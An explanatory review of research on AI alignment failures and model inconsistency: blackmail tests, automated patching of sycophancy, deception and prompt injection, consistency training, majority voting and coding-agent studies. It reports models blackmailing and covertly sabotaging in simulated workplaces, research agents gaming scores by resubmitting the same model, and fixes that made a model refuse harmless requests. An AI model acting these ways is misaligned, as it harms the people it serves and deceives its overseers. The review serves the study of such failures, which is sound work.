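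More importantly, the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an automated assessment that covered many other kinds of behaviour. More generally, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like those in the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving results on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

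Once a developer has trained a model on close copies of a test, a good score on that test no longer shows whether the training fixed the whole class of failures or only the tested cases. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), but they regarded blackmail as a symptom of something broader. Developers have to judge whether a problem is narrow before they train on it, because they can't use the original test to decide afterwards.

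They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results with a different model. Training that model on documents about aligned AIs gave roughly the same scores on realistic chat and agent tests as training it on documents about misaligned ones.

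Other kinds of failure also remained after progress on the blackmail tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other failures in simulated workplaces and found four more kinds across models from several developers, including covert sabotage and help with fraud.

### Ten failures and an automated researcher

The strongest evidence for patching comes from another Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy, deception, hallucination, and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing.

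Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and saw how it scored on three to five benchmarks for that failure. The agents couldn't see the test questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

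The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't score well by fixing only one version of the failure. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

#### How the fixes generalised

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, where the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Finally, the researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI invents new scenarios and talks with the model. The patched models behaved better in almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

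The Petri result is the most convincing of the three. The researchers used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, but they didn't use Petri to choose anything in the main experiments.

The researchers designed all of these tests to examine the same mechanism as the original benchmarks. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on a user's instructions as separate mechanisms, though both are deceptive, and warn that a fix for one may not work for the other. The study shows that a patch can fix a class of failures when researchers have defined the class narrowly and measured it in several ways. Someone who has received only one complaint knows much less about the failure.

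In an additional experiment closer to that situation, one team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark to guide them. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the patched model did worse than before.

The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, using three teams that each optimised for a different benchmark. Typical agents closed 24% to 79% of the gap on their own benchmark. The three winning methods changed the average score on the unseen benchmarks by at most 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale. Even a benchmark with many questions was too narrow to produce a general fix, and a single reported failure covers fewer cases than a benchmark does.

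#### Overcorrection and other side effects

A model can avoid complying with harmful requests by refusing everything, so in the jailbreak experiment Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. Without that check, the rejected methods would have looked better than the accepted ones. They closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods, and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 43.1%. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, far below the required 58%.

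The best method for reducing deception trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one. If the data had contained only false statements, the model could have learned to contradict everything.

The training method mattered as well as the data. For sycophancy, agents restricted to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap, even when they could create any examples they wanted. Agents without that restriction closed 26.4%. Each condition had only one run, but the difference suggests that adding examples can be a weak fix.

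Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix supports a weaker claim. The researchers rejected a method only if its score on a capability test dropped by more than sampling noise could explain. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, all ten patched models scored lower than before. For five of the failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12.0 points.

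None of these drops is conclusive by itself. But if the patches had no effect on instruction-following and the comparisons were independent, scores would fall in all ten comparisons in only about one in 1,000 studies. The comparisons aren't entirely independent, because some share the same untrained model and all use the same questions, but some real loss is still likely. Users of a patched model might get fewer flattering answers but more answers that ignore the format they asked for.

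Noise also affects the headline scores, since each is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers' monitor caught among 1,601 methods, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. For deception, the top method closed more of the gap on the benchmarks than a middling one but did no better on Petri, where lower scores are safer. The top method scored 5.7, the middling one 5.4, and the untrained model 7.5.

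In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Here the agents were optimising for the audit itself, so the score is weaker evidence of generalisation. The researchers also didn't test whether any of the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

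### Whether a list of failures can be complete

One patch may fix a whole class of failures, but there may be many classes. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the number depends on where people use the model. In a bounded domain, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction, the tasks, documents and standards stay much the same, so failures should recur and a limited set of fixes could deal with most of them. In open-ended use, new kinds of failure can keep appearing indefinitely.

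Their argument about open-ended use rests on the assumption that there is an endless series of failures, and that no finite set of fixes that handles the earlier ones also handles the next. If so, any finite set of fixes must miss at least one failure. This follows almost directly from the assumption, so the dispute is about whether the assumption is true.

An endless list of kinds of failure could still be manageable in practice. If the most common kind caused half of all failures, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, fixing the first ten kinds would remove 99.9% of failures. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the worst case. The claim matters most where a single rare failure would be unacceptable.

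For bounded domains, the preprint relies on published classifications of errors. One, ErrorAtlas, sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In another, two error types, AssertionError and NameError, made up 86.35% of failures on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

The HumanEval figure is poor evidence that failures have few causes. A test in HumanEval raises an AssertionError whenever a program runs but returns a wrong result. The label therefore covers everything from a misread question to a missing special case, and failures that share it may need many different patches. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study which found that feedback from running the code was unhelpful for logic errors.

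The idea that a single fix can remove a large class of failures is better supported. In one cited study, letting a model run Python code raised its score on a set of arithmetic-heavy problems from 20.1% to 61.5%. Most of the arithmetic mistakes disappeared, and the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem.

The preprint also proposes a limit on how fast new kinds of failure appear. After *T* observed failures in a bounded domain, the number of kinds discovered is at most

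A + σ ln(*T*)

where *A* and σ are constants for that domain. If discovery follows this limit, finding new kinds soon becomes expensive. With the authors' cautious value of σ = 1.85, it would take about 15 times as many failures to discover five more kinds, and about 220 times as many to discover ten more.

That value is the number of categories in a classification divided by the natural logarithm of the number of failures, with *A* set to zero (for example, 17 / ln(10,000) = 1.85). One total per classification can't show that growth is logarithmic, because many other curves pass through the same point. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this and note that nobody has published a curve showing how the number of kinds increases with the size of a sample of language model failures. They also assume, without measuring it, that a bounded domain has a finite list of kinds. Their suggestion that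 about 50 fixes would cover most failures in many domains is therefore a planning guess.

### Estimating what a log has missed

A developer with a log of failures can estimate how many are still to come from unseen kinds. Suppose the log contains 200 failures and 60 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

60 / 200 = 30%

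We can see why by removing each failure from the log in turn and checking whether any of the other 199 is of the same kind. For 60 failures, none of the others is, so 30% of the failures would have been new to a developer who had seen all the others.

The same method gives the future share of kinds that have occurred once. A removed failure belongs to such a kind if its kind occurs exactly twice in the full log. Suppose 20 kinds occurred twice, accounting for 40 failures, and ten kinds occurred more often, accounting for the other 100. The estimates are then:

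| Kind of failure | Number of kinds | Failures in the log | Estimated share of future failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen at least twice | 30 | 140 | 50% |
| Seen once | 60 | 60 | 20% |
| Not yet seen | Unknown | 0 | 30% |

Thirty patches that each fixed a whole class of failures would remove about half of future failures, and another 60 would raise that to only about 70%. If the model originally failed on 2% of requests, all 90 patches would lower that to about 0.6%, provided they caused no new failures. Patches that covered only the reported wordings would achieve much less.

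The estimate assumes that future failures will come from the same mix as those in the log. User complaints are a biased sample, because people report failures they notice and find annoying. Users can easily spot goblins in a response but may miss a plausible wrong number in a long report. A developer would get a better estimate by checking a random sample of responses, and would need to start a new log after the model or its users change.

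The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides failures into kinds. If there are only a few broad kinds, almost none will occur just once, and the estimate will be close to zero. For planning patches, two failures should count as the same kind only if one patch fixes both, which the developer can check by patching one and testing the other.

If failures are labeled consistently, a log also provides a test of the logarithmic growth that Arbuzov and colleagues propose. If the number of kinds of failure grows as A + σ ln(*T*) after *T* failures, the next failure has about a σ/*T* chance of being a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of kinds seen once divided by *T*, so the number of kinds seen once should stay close to σ, which is about two, as the log grows. A log of 200 failures in which 60 kinds occurred once would be strong evidence against such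 slow growth in that domain.

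## Whether consistency can be trained directly

A patch deals with one class of failures. Developers can also target inconsistency itself by changing what training rewards or how the software produces an answer. Several of these methods don't need known correct answers, which saves the work of collecting them but means the methods can make a wrong answer as consistent as a right one.

### Teaching a model to ignore a hint

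A model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the user mentions a preference for another answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat this form of sycophancy as an inconsistency between two versions of a prompt. They tested two training methods at Google DeepMind.

The first, bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced, has three steps:

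1. The model answers a plain multiple-choice question.
2. The developer adds a hint in favour of a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to the question with the hint by giving its own answer from step 1.

The second method, activation consistency training, works on activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Write h for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the model before training. The method minimises

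‖h(question with hint) − h₀(plain question)‖²

averaged over the model's layers and over the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share. Including every token made training unstable.

The researchers tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, on MMLU questions that included a hint towards a wrong option. Both methods made the models choose the suggested option less often, and by about the same amount. The first method didn't lower accuracy on the same questions without hints, and it raised that accuracy by about two standard errors on the two models with 27 billion parameters. Models trained on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than models trained on their own answers, both at resisting hints and on questions without hints, apart from one tie.

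Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, avoided the suggested option 49% of the time before activation training and 64% after. In a separate experiment, the researchers overwrote its activations on hinted questions with those from the same questions without hints. It then avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, which gives a rough reference point for judging how far the training got.

That is about as high as the score can go. The trained model answers about 59% of plain questions correctly, so it gets 41% wrong. If those errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one 14% of the time even if the hint had no influence. Activation training therefore removed around 40% of the hint's effect.

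A model can score well on this test and still be wrong, because rejecting the hint and choosing a different wrong option counts as a success. The training also ignores correctness. Irpan and colleagues use the model's answer to the plain question as the target even if it is incorrect, which they note differs from an earlier method that left out questions the model got wrong. They also warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe. Apart from side effects, consistency training can at most raise accuracy on hinted questions to the level of plain ones.

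### From hints to rewordings

Paraphrase-aware training applies the same idea to different wordings of a question. Which answer the model should copy is less obvious here, because no wording is the "plain" one. A developer could use the answer to the benchmark's wording, the most common answer across wordings, or the correct answer, if known.

The TruthfulQA results that Faghih and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 suggest what would happen if training made the model give its majority result every time. Accuracy would hardly change, but the model would get 52.7% of the questions right in every wording. Users would benefit because they would no longer get conflicting results from different wordings. However, up to about 8% of the questions would go from right in the original wording to wrong in all of them.

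Using the correct answer as the target avoids this, but then the method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with more varied prompts. It also only works on questions the developer already has answers to.

### Rewarding repeated success

Ordinary RLVR rewards average accuracy, so another option is to reward pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. This favours questions the model already gets right most of the time, and hard questions provide almost no training signal.

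Suppose the software samples eight answers to a question and trains for pass^4. A correct answer receives credit according to how often three of the other seven answers, chosen at random, are all correct. If fewer than four of the eight answers are correct, none receives credit. For a question with *p* = 0.1, only about one group in 200 contains four or more correct answers. A developer could make credit less rare by training for the average first and for pass^4 later.

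The new reward doesn't help with questions that the model almost always gets right. When all eight answers are correct, they earn the same credit, so the model still learns nothing from them under GRPO. Finding the rare failures takes more samples per question.

Penalising variation leads to a similar objective. Pass^2 equals the average score minus the variance within questions, so subtracting that variance from the reward is the same as training for two correct answers in a row. Heavier penalties can backfire. If the penalty has weight λ, a small increase in *p* on one question changes the objective in proportion to

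1 − λ(1 − 2*p*)

This is negative when *p* is below (λ − 1)/(2λ). With λ = 2, training would push the model towards always failing any question with *p* below 0.25, because failing every time incurs no penalty for variation.

The last row of the table gives an objective that needs no answer key. It rewards the model when two attempts agree, assuming all wrong answers are the same. A negative number means training would lower *p*.

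| What training maximises | Weight on a small gain at *p* = 0.2 | Weight at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1 | 1 |
| pass^2 (average minus variance) | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Average minus twice the variance | −0.2 | 2.6 |
| Agreement between two attempts | −1.2 | 1.6 |

Rewarding agreement pushes the model towards whichever result is already more common on each question, and the dividing line is *p* = 0.5. These weights treat each question separately, but real training on one question also changes *p* on others.

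Some variation may not be worth removing. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) collected 1,140 runs from six models on 19 tasks that required calls to other software. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to those tools. Agents with more consistent tool choices succeeded more often, while variation in the details had no significant relationship with success. Rewarding identical text would train models to remove differences like these. But the link between consistent tool choice and success is only a correlation, and easy tasks could produce both.

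### Majority voting

A developer can also leave the model alone, sample several answers to each question and return the most common one. If an answer is simply right or wrong, the majority of five independent answers is correct with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct answers.

| One answer (*p*) | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
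|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

Voting makes the more likely result more certain, whether or not it is right. On a benchmark where half the questions have *p* = 0.7 and half have *p* = 0.4, a vote of five raises average accuracy only from 55% to 57.7%. The chance of getting the same question right twice in a row rises more, from 32.5% to 40.1%. On the harder questions, both measures fall.

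The table shows the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are identical. If they all differ, two correct votes out of five are enough to win, so at *p* = 0.4 the correct answer would win at least 66% of the time instead of 32%. Voting therefore works better on a calculation that can go wrong in many ways than on a true-or-false question.

Five answers also take about five times as much compute to generate as one. The software also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays or programs.

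When several copies of a model discuss a question, the group doesn't reliably adopt a correct answer held by a minority. IEEE Spectrum's *AI’s Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse* describes a study of medical diagnosis in which groups of agents ignored or overruled correct members between 24% and 38% of the time across six datasets. If the underlying model lacks the relevant knowledge, every agent may also give the same wrong answer.

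### The same input, the same output

Thinking Machines found that rounding can change a model's answer even at temperature 0. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

The Thinking Machines engineers made the server add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it was handling. All 1,000 responses to their test prompt were then identical, but a speed test took about 60% longer.

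This fix makes answers repeatable but not more accurate, because there is no reason to expect rounding errors to favour the right answer. For each exact prompt, *p* becomes 0 or 1, so a tester who repeats a prompt ten times on such a server learns no more than from asking once.

Deterministic output lets engineers reproduce a reported failure exactly and check whether a software change altered the output. But whether a user gets a useful answer depends on what the model does consistently.

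### Claude's repeated mistakes on ten coding tasks

The main objection to training for consistency is that a model can be consistently wrong. *Consistency Amplifies* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 71% of Claude's failures came from "making the same incorrect assumption across all runs".

Mehta chose ten tasks involving Astropy, an astronomy library, from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. Mehta ran three models, all now old, five times on each task at temperature 0.5. A run succeeded if the model's patch passed the project's tests.

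| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 29 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Typical variation in number of steps | 15.2% | 32.2% | 47.0% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Tasks solved in some runs | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tasks never solved | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Share of failures from tasks never solved | 71% (15 of 21) | 74% (25 of 34) | 83% (40 of 48) |

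The 71% is a share of failed runs. Fifteen of Claude's 21 failures came from three tasks that it failed five times each, so the evidence for repeated misreading is three bugs in one library. Mehta, the paper's only author, decided which failures counted as misreadings by examining each failed run and its patch. The paper acknowledges that this labelling wasn't blinded.

The last row, derived from the paper's results for each task, shows that an even larger share of GPT-5's and Llama's failures came from tasks they never solved, although both models were less consistent by Mehta's measure. Mehta reports whether failures repeated the same mistake only for Claude, so the other two models' failures may not all have done so. But the 71% alone can't show that Claude's consistency caused its failures to concentrate on a few tasks, because hard tasks have that effect on any model.

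Mehta's measure of consistency is also rather indirect. It compares how many steps a model took from run to run, regardless of what the model did in those steps, and each of the 150 runs followed a different sequence of actions. No model was significantly more or less accurate on tasks where its step count was steadier, but with ten tasks per model, only a very strong relationship would have been significant.

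Mehta concludes that consistency amplifies outcomes, because Claude succeeded in all 25 runs on tasks it had understood and in none of the 15 runs on tasks it had misunderstood. The two remaining tasks are in a separate "mixed results" group, which guarantees that the other groups score either 100% or 0%. The split between them therefore adds little evidence for Mehta's conclusion.

One of the failures provides the clearest support. Astropy silently converted one kind of array into another type when somebody added it to a table, and the expected fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that a future version would remove it. GPT-5 made a similar mistake five times. Llama, which solved almost nothing else, removed the code in one of its five runs and passed.

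Claude solved six of the ten tasks in at least three runs, so a majority vote would have raised its score only from 58% to 60%, if software could have matched equivalent patches. The same vote would have raised GPT-5's score from 32% to 40%, because more of its results were mixed.

A larger study by Mehta, which tested four models on 50 tasks from five projects, gives better evidence that models repeat particular mistakes. GPT-5 consistently submitted patches that failed the tests on 19 tasks, and Llama 4 did so on 33. The patches for these tasks were far more similar across runs than those for tasks with varying results. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models consistently failed.

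### When a repeatable error is easier to handle

Defenders of consistency reply that people can find and correct a repeatable error more easily than an occasional one. Rabanser and colleagues make part of this argument. If an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, people can do those tasks themselves and leave the rest to the agent.

Repeatable errors also take less testing to find and to check after a repair. One run is enough to find an error that occurs every time, but it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs 20% of the time. If the model used to fail a question every time, a single success after the repair shows that something has changed. Showing that a failure rate has fallen from 20% to 2% takes dozens of runs.

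All of this requires a person or program that can recognise a wrong answer. Without such a check, disagreement between runs is often the only warning a user gets, and there is no warning when the model makes the same error every time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta measured how useful that warning is with 8,000 runs of four models on 200 HotpotQA questions. When a model took at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, it was right 82–87% of the time. With four or more sequences, it was right 41–65% of the time.

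Users could therefore treat disagreement as a reason to check an answer, although it is far from a perfect signal. When a question the model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the first showed more variation in 62–78% of pairs, depending on the measure and model, compared with 50% by chance. Even on the most consistent questions, 13–18% of answers were wrong.

Training for consistency could make disagreement between a model's answers a less useful sign of error. If the training makes a model give its usual answer every time, the disagreement disappears both from questions it gets wrong and from those it gets right. A developer would then have to measure whether the model makes fewer errors and whether the remaining ones are harder to detect.

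Models from different companies share some errors, so asking another company's model is an imperfect substitute. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on 32 difficult medical cases. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture.

The models' errors overlap less than these examples suggest. Two systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of the time, compared with an expected 66.8% if their failures had been independent. The benchmark also concentrates on cases where leading models fail, so errors on routine cases may overlap less. A second model is still a useful check, but its agreement isn't strong evidence that an answer is right.

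Program tests are a better check. In Mehta's larger study, choosing a patch that passed the tests from among three runs would have raised Claude's success rate from 65% to 74% and GPT-5's from 44% to 58%. Retrying helps only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. On other tasks, the tests can detect the failure but can't provide a different approach.

Correcting a known error can be difficult too. Mehta added an instruction meant to stop models from misinterpreting the task, and GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% while Claude's went from 65.2% to 64.8%. With another instruction, which directed GPT-5 towards the tests, its success rate was 44.0% and its average run grew from 10.5 steps to 17.2. Neither instruction significantly improved success rates.

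A person may be able to correct an error that a general instruction doesn't. An Astropy developer who read Claude's patch could see after just one run that the conversion was still there and tell the agent to delete it. A company that accepted patches without review or adequate tests would get the same wrong fix every time.
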